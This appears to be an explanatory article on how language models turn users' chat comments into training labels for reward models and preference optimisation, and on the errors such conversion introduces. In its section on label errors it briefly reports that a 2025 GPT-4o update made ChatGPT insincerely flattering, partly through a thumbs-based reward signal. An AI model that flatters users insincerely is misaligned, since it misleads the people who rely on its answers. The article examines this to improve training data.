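# How reliably language models turn human feedback into labels, and which errors matter for alignment

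## From a person's comment to a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to continue text and later learn to act as assistants. Much of the later training relies on human feedback. People judge the model's responses, and training makes the responses they favour more likely. This is also a main tool of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between its responses, fit a scoring model to those preferences, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well.

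The recipe is designed for structured judgements, such as a click or a choice between two responses. People talking to an assistant rarely judge it that way. They write "no, I meant the other table", or they rephrase their question. Standard training methods cannot use such sentences directly, so developers use another language model, the converter, to turn each comment into a label from a fixed label scheme. The scheme may be a set of categories, a range of scores or a list of features.

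### Why developers want the conversion

Users rarely give explicit ratings. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found thumbs ratings on only 0.6% of the turns in a sample from a Google coding assistant. Paid annotators can fill the gap, but Lambert puts even a small contract for preference data at around $500,000. Feedback from ordinary users costs far less, and Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, add that it may represent real use better than annotators' judgements.

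Comments are plentiful. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports unsolicited feedback in 77 of 223 conversations from a public collection of chats. Much of it was implicit feedback, meaning a judgement expressed through an ordinary follow-up message, such as a correction or a rephrased request. A comment can also include the reason for the judgement, which a thumbs-down does not.

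### One comment, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to change the date format in an orders file and an invoices file. The assistant's first reply breaks the orders file and doesn't change the invoices file. The programmer complains, and the next reply repairs the orders file but still doesn't change the invoices file. The programmer writes, "better, but you ignored the second file again".

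The converter has to detect which messages contain feedback, since most follow-up messages are just new requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count as feedback any part of a user's message that refers to part of the model's last response. They gave an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, a description of five kinds of feedback (a repeated request, a correction with details, a correction without them, a request for clarification, and praise) and asked it to quote the words that expressed the feedback. A script then discarded any answer whose quoted words did not occur in the user's messages. *TRACE* (2026), a system that searches agents' conversation logs for dissatisfied users, instead gives each signal a weight, multiplies it by the detector's confidence and keeps the largest product. If that product is 0.7 or higher, the session goes on to a diagnosis step. Signals with a weight of 0.5 can never trigger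 that step, however many there are, because the rule does not add them up.

The next step is to determine the comment's polarity, which is whether it is positive, negative or neutral about the response it follows. The programmer's comment is both positive and negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had the same problem with a real message, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", and used a fixed order of precedence to choose a single label. They had to do this for only 5 of 443 annotated user turns. Their most detailed label scheme has six options: praise, four kinds of negative feedback, and no feedback. Under such a scheme, the programmer's comment would most likely be labeled a correction with details, which omits the praise in "better".

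The converter must then decide what the attitude applies to. Nam and colleagues treat the sentiment of a user's message as a score for the assistant turn just before it. That is a sensible default, but it fits this comment badly because "again" also refers to the earlier reply, and the complaint concerns only one file, while the work on the other may now be fine. Some schemes split the judgement into parts. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a converter that rates an agent's run from -1 to 1 on three axes: whether it did what the user asked, whether it worked efficiently and safely, and whether the user's feedback expressed acceptance or rejection. Outside chat, the comment may concern a state, meaning the situation an agent was in when it acted.

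Finally, the label becomes a number or a preference. Nam and colleagues map five sentiment categories onto scores from -1 to 1. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sort follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction, discard the neutral level and number the rest from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The programmer's comment would probably be classed as "error correction", which is a 2. A single score loses a lot of detail. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a redundant but correct response and a compact one full of typos might both get 0.8. The programmer's comment could also be recorded as a preference, because "better" ranks the latest reply above the earlier one. Storing only this preference would keep the comparison, which the score of 2 drops, but lose the complaint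 about the missing file.

### What training does with the label

Preference data consist of pairs of responses, usually to the same prompt, with a record of which one the judge preferred. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one response, sometimes on an eight-point scale that allows no ties, but Lambert notes that training commonly uses only which response was preferred. The preferred response may still be wrong, since it only has to be judged better than the other. Developers can also build pairs from scores by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Ordinary chat logs seldom contain two responses to the same prompt, and Peng and colleagues train on single scored responses instead.

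A reward model extends these records to responses that nobody has judged. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers usually make one by fitting a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The standard way of fitting it uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

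P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% probability of preference, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each pair. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these penalties unchanged. Peng and colleagues use a related method, ordinal regression, for their four-level scores. Their model estimates the probabilities that satisfaction exceeds levels 1, 2 and 3, then adds all three to 1 to get the reward, so estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would give a reward of 2.5.

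The policy is the model that developers are training. In the classic recipe, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a mathematical fact: for any reward, one can write down the policy that best trades reward against the penalty. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the policy itself, as β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term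 cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences, so developers can fit the policy straight to the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ).

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives to it. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the opposite order. So a pair with a flipped label causes the largest updates when the policy had the order right. Peng and colleagues combine the two approaches by using their reward model to guide DPO while the policy is still producing new responses.

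### How a label can be wrong

In a reading error, the label misstates what the speaker meant. Nam and colleagues' converter, Gemini 1.5 Flash, often labeled messages negative when they were mostly pasted error logs. In an attribution error, the converter gets the attitude right but attaches it to the wrong response, state or feature, as when it counts the programmer's complaint about the invoices file against the repaired orders file.

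In a target error, the label records the attitude correctly, but training should not reward that attitude. Peng and colleagues found users reacting angrily to justified refusals. Interpreting comments more accurately would not prevent this kind of error, which can occur even when the feedback is a click. Frik and colleagues recount OpenAI's 2025 report that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT insincerely flattering. OpenAI named an added reward signal, based partly on thumbs ratings, as one contributing factor.

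Any of these errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors are unrelated to any property of the response, the speaker or the topic, as when a converter flips one label in twenty by chance. Systematic errors lean one way, either for all items or for items with some property, as when a converter takes every terse comment for an angry one. Bias can arise even before labelling. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction at all, so a set of accurate labels may still over-represent them.

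Random error can distort a result more than systematic error does. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, simulated students' performance as a function of a score for how specific their goals were, with a true slope of 0.50. Raising every specificity score by one point left the estimated slope at 0.49, the same as with perfect scores, while adding random noise to the scores lowered it to 0.29. Similarly, shifting every reward by the same amount does not affect a Bradley-Terry reward model. A bias that affects only some responses does matter, because it can change their order.

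### Measuring a converter

To measure errors, researchers compare the converter's labels with those of a careful human. The table below is a confusion matrix, which shows how often each combination of human label and converter label occurs. The counts are invented, but the totals for the human's labels follow the proportions that Peng and colleagues estimated for WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They estimated that about 1% of follow-up messages were positive, 17% negative and 82% neutral.

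| Human label | Converter: positive | Converter: negative | Converter: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Negative | 2 | 120 | 48 | 170 |
| Neutral | 3 | 40 | 777 | 820 |
| Total | 10 | 160 | 830 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of labels on which the two agree, here (5 + 120 + 777) / 1,000, or 90.2%. Precision and recall apply to one category at a time. The converter labelled 160 messages negative, and 120 of them were, so its precision for negative feedback is 75%. It found 120 of the 170 messages that were actually negative, so its recall is 71%.

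Accuracy overstates a converter's performance when one category dominates. A program that always answered "neutral" would score 82% on these messages without finding any feedback. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The estimated chance agreement is the human's share times the converter's share for each label, summed over the labels: 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.17 × 0.16 + 0.82 × 0.83, or about 0.71. Kappa is then (0.902 − 0.708) / (1 − 0.708), or 0.66, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program that always answers "neutral" would get 0. For comparison, two of Liu and colleagues' human annotators had a kappa of 0.74 when choosing between positive, negative and no feedback.

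These figures don't measure the accuracy of the labels that reach training. If a developer discards the messages labeled neutral, as Peng and colleagues do, the 53 comments that the converter wrongly called neutral are wasted, but they teach the reward model nothing false. Of the 170 labels that remain, 45 are wrong, which is more than a quarter of the training set, even though the converter has 90% accuracy.

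The harm a converter's errors do depends not only on its error rate but also on which responses get the wrong labels and what the reward model learns from them. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels that had penalised justified refusals, some 0.3% of a dataset of roughly 186,000. Without this correction, the accuracy of their smaller reward model on test cases where refusing was right fell from 90% to 29%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a far less accurate converter, and only 43% of the passages it flagged matched the human annotation. Yet the models they trained on responses it marked as praised beat the untuned versions in 69% to 81.5% of a human judge's comparisons. That result is weaker than it looks, because an untuned model would probably improve after training on almost any decent chat responses.

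## Finding feedback in conversations and judging its polarity

Published accuracy figures for finding feedback and judging its polarity vary widely. Some of the variation comes from the models, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers counted as feedback.

### What counts as feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed their five feedback categories in 2024 so that an annotator could apply them from the text alone, without guessing at the user's state of mind. One of the researchers used them to label 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models, and found 101 cases of feedback. Liu and colleagues later adopted the same categories.

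| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the last request again, often in other words | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and helps to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Only points out an error | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the response should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
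| Positive feedback | Confirms that the response was good, or gives thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The first four categories count as negative. That is debatable for requests for clarification, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues themselves place somewhere between praise and complaint, since the user seems to think the response was on the right track. Peng and colleagues use five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They put relevant follow-up questions under positive engagement because a user who asks one is still involved in the conversation. "Can you explain the second step?" could therefore be a complaint under one scheme and get the second-best score under the other. A better converter wouldn't resolve this, because the researchers disagree about what the question shows.

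Studies also disagree about users who move on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped an earlier scheme's category for users who ignore an error and carry on, because such messages contain no feedback. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) counts moving on to the next stage as approval. That makes sense for its experiment, a game in which players have little reason to continue until the model has got the current step right. But in an open-ended chat, a user may change the subject after a good answer or give up after a bad one.

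### The first converters

Both 2024 studies used models that are now old. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, which flagged 134 passages as feedback in the hand-labelled conversations. Of these, 58 matched one of the 101 cases that humans had labelled. To count as a match, a passage had to lie inside the human-labelled passage and be at least half as long. Only 38 of the 58 also had the right category, and Mixtral never used the category "make aware without correction".

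Some of the mismatches were judgement calls. In one conversation, the assistant explained how it worked and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new request. Humans also disagreed about such cases. When a second annotator relabelled some of the conversations, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.65 on whether there was feedback, and they chose the same category for 79% of the cases both found.

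Mixtral never confused positive with negative feedback. This result is encouraging but weak, because the sample had only nine positive cases to confuse.

The prompt made a large difference. When the researchers removed the categories and asked only for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction, with a rating from 1 to 5, Mixtral returned 693 passages. None matched the human labels, and many were the user's original request, which came before there was any response to judge. The researchers also asked Mixtral how confident it was in each label, hoping to discard the doubtful ones, but it gave the maximum confidence to over 96% of them.

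Chen and colleagues tested a converter in a much narrower setting. A person described abstract shapes, and a model, IDEFICS2-8B, had to select the right ones from a set of ten. The person could see the selections and react to them over several turns. Afterwards, the original version of the same model read the conversation and labelled each action the player had taken as positive or negative, with a neutral label also available in some runs. Chen and colleagues reasoned that people express approval and frustration in a fairly small range of ways, so a model can recognise these reactions even when it is bad at the task.

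Their prompt included the instruction "Lean towards negative if it sounds neutral". This makes positive labels rarer and more accurate, but makes some negative labels wrong. That was a good trade here because their most successful training method used only the actions labelled positive. Hired workers then judged whether the speaker had been satisfied. Fewer than 10% of the actions labelled positive had drawn a negative reaction, and the converter got more than 60% of all labels right. Chen and colleagues describe the first result as precision above 90%, but that figure counts positive labels as correct even when the reaction was neutral. The precision for actual approval was therefore lower, though they don't state it separately.

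Accuracy stayed stable over several rounds of play and retraining. The labels were good enough to raise the share of games won from 31% to 82% over six rounds. But almost every message in this game reacts to the last move, so the converter rarely had to work out whether a message contained feedback, a task Mixtral did poorly.

### Excerpts and whole conversations

Liu and colleagues provide a harder test because they labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, rather than only the feedback they noticed. Of these conversations, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of the researchers labelled the same subset, about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or none, and 0.60 on all six labels.

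The converter was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Liu and colleagues tried it with the 2024 prompt and with a new one that included worked examples. They also compared short excerpts, consisting of a request, a response and the user's next message, with whole conversations. These are the accuracies they report, in per cent:

| Input | Prompt | Feedback or none | Positive, negative or none | Six labels |
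|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 2024 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| Excerpts | New | 81.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 |
| Whole conversations | 2024 | 31.5 | 30.1 | 22.3 |
| Whole conversations | New | 41.6 | 55.4 | 49.0 |

In the first and last rows, accuracy is lower on the two-way choice (feedback or none) than on the three-way choice (positive, negative or none). That can't be right if both use the same turns, because any turn that a converter labels correctly on the three-way choice is still correct when positive and negative are merged into "feedback".

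The detailed scores, which are still in the latest version of the paper, show that the two-way and three-way results do not come from the same set of turns. For the new prompt on whole conversations, the two-way results imply that 67% of turns contain feedback. The three-way results include averages weighted by label frequency, which imply that about 75% of turns contain no feedback, 24% are negative and under 1% are positive. That last figure also conflicts with the reported recall for positive turns. A recall of 32.00% requires at least 25 positive turns, which would be under 1% only in a set of more than 2,500 turns, but Liu and colleagues annotated about 440.

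Neither the human agreement figures nor one comparison on the excerpts depends on any of this. The counts in that comparison exactly fit the 107 feedback turns in the original annotations, of which GPT-4o-mini found 48 with the 2024 prompt and 74 with the new one. The examples in the new prompt probably helped, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues had found that examples seemed to confuse Mixtral. The reported precision of 100% on excerpts is less useful. Liu and colleagues state that every excerpt ends in feedback, which would make false alarms impossible, but their detailed results also include turns without feedback.

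GPT-4o-mini did poorly on whole conversations with both sets of labels, though its exact accuracy is unknown. It got 42% on the first set, where a program that always answered "feedback" would get 67%, and 55% on the second, where one that always answered "none" would get 75%. On the three-way results, its kappa was about 0.11, compared with 0.74 between the humans, and only 30% of its negative labels were correct. The scoring code may have matched some labels to the wrong turns, which would make the model look worse than it was. Until someone rescores the data, the safest reading is that GPT-4o-mini did noticeably worse on whole conversations than on excerpts, by an uncertain amount.

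### Sentiment in a coding assistant

The results in Nam and colleagues look much better. They studied about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled roughly 7% of the messages negative and 1% positive, while developers rated 0.6% with a thumbs up or down. Another 75% were neutral, and the rest were opening messages, which have no earlier response to react to. Nam and colleagues ran a second pass on the messages labelled negative to separate the developers' own words from pasted error logs.

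To check the labels, two of the researchers read 50 turns from each category in context. They agreed well (kappa = 0.72) and settled their differences by discussion. Gemini's label matched theirs 75% of the time overall, with 69% agreement for positive turns, 75% for neutral ones and 85% for negative ones.

These figures suggest that the negative labels are fairly trustworthy, but that Gemini may have missed most of the messages that express sentiment. The researchers presumably sorted turns by Gemini's labels, since they had no others. If so, a quarter of the turns that Gemini called neutral actually expressed sentiment. Neutral turns made up 75% of the total, so Gemini would have missed sentiment in about 19% of all messages. It flagged 8% of messages, and under 7% would have been flagged correctly, so its recall would be only about a quarter. This estimate is rough because it rests on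 50 neutral turns. The true error rate for neutral labels could easily be 15% or 40%, which would put recall anywhere from over a third to under a fifth.

Nam and colleagues wanted to find interesting conversations for people to read, and low recall is not a serious problem for that purpose. It would matter to anyone who used the 8% to measure how often developers were pleased or annoyed.

Nam and colleagues also compared Gemini's labels with developers' own ratings on the 32 turns where the developer had clicked thumbs up or down and Gemini had found positive or negative sentiment. The association was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but they don't report how often the two agreed.

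### Rare praise and false alarms

WildChat is a larger and more varied source. Peng and colleagues took 10,000 follow-up messages from it and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, classify them by polarity. The model labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive, and the earlier confusion matrix uses these proportions.

They checked this first pass only lightly, inspecting 200 of the messages and reporting high accuracy for the positive and negative ones without giving a number. If they drew the 200 at random, about 34 would have been negative and only two positive. They report that 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the last response and 14% were relevant follow-up questions.

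For the full dataset, they switched to the five-level scheme and told the converter to choose neutral ambiguity unless it had strong evidence for another label. They then changed a neutral message's label to positive if the user gave positive feedback on a similar topic within two turns of it. This added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. They supported the rule with a sample of 20 cases, 18 of which fitted it.

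These figures imply about 55,000 positive labels in a final dataset of 186,000, or nearly 30%. In the first pass, only one in 18 non-neutral messages was positive. Most of the positive labels must therefore come from follow-up questions and the similarity rule rather than from explicit praise. Their accuracy depends largely on whether engagement indicates a good response.

Peng and colleagues checked 100 items from the finished dataset and observed "little noise". Even if all 100 had been correct, the sample would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. Across the dataset, that rate would mean about 5,600 wrong labels, ten times as many as the 572 wrongly penalised refusals that had a large effect on their reward model.

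Because praise is rare, even a very good converter can produce a dataset in which most of the turns labelled as praise aren't praise. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 turns are positive, and that a converter finds 90% of them but wrongly labels 2% of the other turns as positive. It will produce 90 true positives and 198 false ones (2% of 9,900), so its precision will be 90 / (90 + 198), or 31%.

With the same error rates, the converter would be far more precise on complaints. If 1,700 of the 10,000 turns are negative, it will find 1,530 of them and mislabel 166 (2%) of the other 8,300 as negative, for a precision of 90%. To be as precise on praise, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

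This is why instructions such as "default to neutral" can be worthwhile even though they lower recall. If a more cautious prompt found only half of the praise but mislabeled just 0.1% of the other turns as praise, it would return 50 real positives and about 10 false ones, for a precision of 83%. Whether a developer should accept the lower recall depends on how much data they can do without, which is usually a lot if they have millions of conversations.

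A test set with equal numbers of each label hides the problem because praise is as common in it as any other label. To know how clean their training data will be, developers need to apply the test's error rates to the label frequencies in their own logs.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' training results may show some of this dilution. They found about 15 times as many negative as positive examples in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and a two-category variant of their converter had 50% precision for positive feedback. GPT-4 rated their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on responses labelled as praised, above the untuned one 78% of the time. When the model was trained on randomly chosen chats instead, the figure was 75%. That small advantage is about what one would expect if many of the responses labelled as praised were ordinary ones, but it could also mean that users' praise is a weak guide to quality.

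### How common is dissatisfaction?

How often feedback occurs is uncertain. gpt-oss-120b found positive or negative feedback in 18% of WildChat follow-ups. Liu and colleagues, labelling by hand, found it in the first follow-up message of 30 of their 34 WildChat conversations (88%). Their scheme includes rephrased requests and requests for clarification, many of which would have looked neutral in Peng and colleagues' first pass. Their sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

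OpenAI's figures show more praise than complaints, the reverse of the usual balance. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations with a converter that read the user's next message and labelled the interaction good, bad or unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. By contrast, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by 17 to 1 in WildChat, as labelled by gpt-oss-120b, and by about 7 to 1 at Google. Differences in the kind of work people were doing explain only part of this gap, because even for technical help ChatGPT had 2.7 good interactions for each bad one.

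ChatGPT's users may have been happier, especially as its models improved. The converter may also have counted something as good that the others counted as neutral, such as cheerfully continuing the conversation. OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders can't check whether it did. The ratio could still be useful for tracking changes over time if the bias stays constant, but it shouldn't be compared with figures from other converters.

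Humans also may not have been able to provide a firm standard for this converter. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's study, the validation used 149 WildChat conversations, and agreement between human annotators on interaction quality had a kappa of just 0.13, which is barely better than chance.

A similar problem appears in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini to label whether the assistant had completed the user's task. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 WildChat conversations, except for some that weren't in English. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. The model's labels matched one researcher's on 52% and the other's on 39%. Many of the disagreements between the researchers involved conversations without a real task, such as when a user writes "Hi" and the assistant asks how it can help. One researcher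 labelled these completed and the other did not.

Agreement between human annotators seems to depend on what they are asked. It is around 0.7 when they look for feedback in the user's words, as in the studies by Liu and Nam and their colleagues, and much lower when they judge whether an interaction went well overall. On that overall judgment, a converter's low agreement with any one annotator is weak evidence that it reads poorly.

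### Tests of newer models

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so newer ones probably read explicit comments better. The 2026 studies support this only indirectly, because each tests a somewhat different task.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging result. It tested GPT-5.1 on 824 messages from 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. A message counted as dissatisfied if it came straight after one of those responses, and 17.8% did. The paper measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and a perfect detector 100%.

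GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it saw only the user's message. Adding the assistant's previous response lowered this to about 20%, barely above chance, perhaps partly because the model mistook a change of subject for annoyance. In an example from the study, the user moved on to another piece of code without being dissatisfied, and GPT-5.1 misjudged the message only when it could see the previous response. This matters because most of the converters described above read the surrounding conversation, which they need to recognise a rephrased request.

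BERT-small, a tiny language model that Saito and colleagues trained on part of the data, scored 33%. The comparison slightly favors BERT-small, because its training data included other messages from some of the same conversations. BERT-small also gave a probability for each message. If GPT-5.1 gave only a yes or no, its precision-recall curve would be very coarse, which could have lowered its score.

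More importantly, many of the "dissatisfied" messages in this test contain no complaint, so the low scores don't show that GPT-5.1 misreads complaints. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and then wrote "5 more". That user had marked the ten ideas as unsatisfying, but a careful human reader would probably not have guessed this from the conversation. The scores reflect dissatisfaction that users leave unsaid, as well as any errors the model makes with what they do say. The other studies can't measure unstated dissatisfaction, because their human labels come from outsiders reading the same text as the converter. A converter could agree perfectly with those outsiders and still miss most of the dissatisfaction that users feel.

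Newer models did better at a comparison task in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026). Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini judged which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying, and human annotators did the same for 175 pairs. Excluding ties, the models agreed with the humans 76% of the time (kappa 0.53). The humans agreed with each other only 65% of the time (kappa 0.30). When both models gave the same answer, they agreed with the humans 83% of the time. Running two converters and keeping only the labels they agree on may therefore be a cheap way to get cleaner data.

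However, leaving out the ties makes the models look better than they are. Humans answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while GPT-5-mini did so for 7% of pairs and Gemma 4 for under 1%. If models are similarly unlikely to label a message neutral, this would be a serious problem in chat logs, where most messages are neutral and mislabeling even a small share of them as praise would produce more false praise than real praise. The study didn't test this, and its dialogues were task-oriented rather than ordinary chats.

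*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) follows up the 2024 work on naturally occurring feedback. It keeps the five categories but replaces Mixtral with Qwen3-30B, a newer open model. The paper doesn't report Qwen's precision or recall, so it's unclear how much the change of model helped. As a second filter, Gemini 3 Flash decided whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question. A human reviewed 165 of these decisions and judged 86% correct and 7% wrong, but lacked the knowledge to assess the rest.

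Another of their checks suggests that real feedback is still much harder to work with than synthetic feedback. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide whether a revised response had dealt with the user's complaint. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.81 on synthetic complaints that described a known error, but only 0.24 on complaints from real conversations. Real users often don't explain what they want, so in many cases neither the model nor the annotator had enough information to judge.

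None of these studies repeats Liu and colleagues' test with a current model. In that test, a converter labels every turn of real conversations, and humans have labelled the same turns. Repeating it would be fairly easy because the 109 annotated conversations are public.

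## What gets misread, and what the words leave out

A label can be wrong because the language model misread the user's words, or because the words never expressed the user's judgement. When a user writes "5 more" after a disappointing list, for example, even a perfect reader would have very little evidence of the disappointment. A better language model would help with misreadings, but it can't recover a judgement that the user never expressed.

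### Pasted errors and changes of topic

Programmers often paste an error message into a chat with only a few words of their own, such as "still not working", or none. Gemini 1.5 Flash frequently labelled these messages negative, presumably because error logs are full of words like "failed" and "fatal". Nam and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to classify each message Gemini had labelled negative as an error log, a person's writing or a mixture, and to copy out the human part. They then repeated the sentiment analysis on that part alone.

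This fix is sensible and takes little effort, though Nam and colleagues don't report how many labels it changed. It corrects errors in only one direction, because messages first labelled neutral are never rechecked. It also discards evidence. When the researchers labelled messages by hand, they counted a user as unsatisfied if the assistant's last suggestion had directly caused a new error. A message containing only the log of that error is evidence that the assistant's code failed, whatever the programmer's mood, but removing the log leaves nothing to label.

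The sentiment prompt also differed from the hand-labelling rules in being about emotional tone rather than satisfaction. It included only the message itself. The hand-labelling rules gave "Why did you use a deprecated library?" as an example of an unsatisfied user, but judged for tone alone, that could pass for an ordinary question. This difference may explain some of the dissatisfaction that Gemini seems to have missed.

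A model can mistake a change of topic for dissatisfaction, as GPT-5.1 did in a coding conversation from the study by Saito and colleagues. The user's message was a single line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)", which didn't respond to the explanation before it. Earlier research found that dissatisfied users sometimes change the subject, but satisfied users do too, so the cue is weak.

Nam and colleagues handled such cases well by letting annotators answer "Cannot Judge", which their rules recommended for unrelated questions and for errors pasted without comment. Most converters have only a neutral label for them, which lumps together users who had no complaint and users whose opinion the text doesn't reveal.

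### Sarcasm and politeness

Sarcasm can reverse a label. A model could mistake "Great, now it doesn't even compile" for praise because of the word "great". Praise is so rare in chat logs that a few such mistakes would make up a noticeable share of the positive labels.

Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, tested how well models recognise seven types of sarcasm in 690 lines of television dialogue. Four annotators agreed on a label for each line, and a fifth then relabelled all of them. The table shows how often, in per cent, the fifth annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, each matched the agreed label. One prompt asked Claude to reason step by step. The other asked it to name the emotion of the situation and the emotion of the remark, and compare them.

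| Type | Example or description | Claude, step by step | Claude, emotions | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | Resentment behind politeness | 6 | 9 | 39 |
| Polite | "Wow, what an interesting outfit you've chosen." | 10 | 33 | 57 |
| Manic | Chaotic over-enthusiasm | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Obnoxious | "Did you get your license in a cereal box?" | 25 | 39 | 67 |
| Raging | Exaggerated anger | 25 | 42 | 71 |
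| Self-deprecating | Mockery of oneself | 26 | 35 | 87 |
| Deadpan | "That's just the best news I've heard all day." | 33 | 50 | 55 |
| Not sarcasm | | 91 | 66 | 95 |

These very low scores overstate the damage to polarity labels. Confusing brooding with deadpan sarcasm would do no harm, because both usually express displeasure. The harmful mistake is taking a sarcastic remark at face value. Gao and colleagues found that models often defaulted to "not sarcasm" or "deadpan" when unsure, and both errors count equally in the per-type scores.

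The human annotator had the most trouble with brooding, deadpan and polite sarcasm. Gao and colleagues point out that these types depend heavily on tone of voice and on the relationship between the speakers, which a transcript omits. Because that information is missing, reading the text better could remove only part of the difficulty.

The emotion prompt caught more sarcasm, but it also mislabeled a third of the sincere lines as sarcastic. In chat logs, those false alarms would outweigh the gain. If 10 of 1,000 follow-up messages were sarcastic, a converter with these error rates would wrongly flag about 333 sincere messages with the emotion prompt and about 87 with the other, both far more than the 10 real cases.

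A more recent method breaks the task into steps. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, have one model score how positive the literal words are, from -1 to 1. Others imagine the situation behind the remark and score how a person would normally feel about it. The basic test for sarcasm is then whether the signs differ:

sign(literal evaluation) ≠ sign(expected evaluation),

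where scores within 0.05 of zero count as neutral. For "Great job, you deleted the table", the literal score is positive and the expected one negative. The test catches too much on its own, since a flat "the table is gone" is neutral in its wording and bad in its expected evaluation, but isn't sarcastic. Another model therefore scores whether the speaker intended the mismatch, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) combines the signals. The method beat earlier ones on standard sarcasm benchmarks.

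Their system sees only the remark and has to guess the situation, whereas a converter can also see the response the user is reacting to. But to tell a sincere "great job" from a sarcastic one, the converter has to judge whether the response was any good, and its judgment then influences a label that should record the user's. That judgment may be least reliable where the user's comment is most needed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in responses and had Gemini 3 Flash choose between a corrected version and one that still contained the error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could also fix the error unaided, but only 72% when it had needed a user's feedback to fix it.

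Newer models still miss some sarcasm, at least outside English. *VakyArth* (2026) tested five models in four Indian languages. In one example, an aunt greets a latecomer in Punjabi with "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program", and all five models interpreted this as a warm welcome. They also interpreted a Malayalam-speaking father's remark that he couldn't even breathe in his house as a sign of a lung problem. The models include Llama-3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, so the strongest current models may do better.

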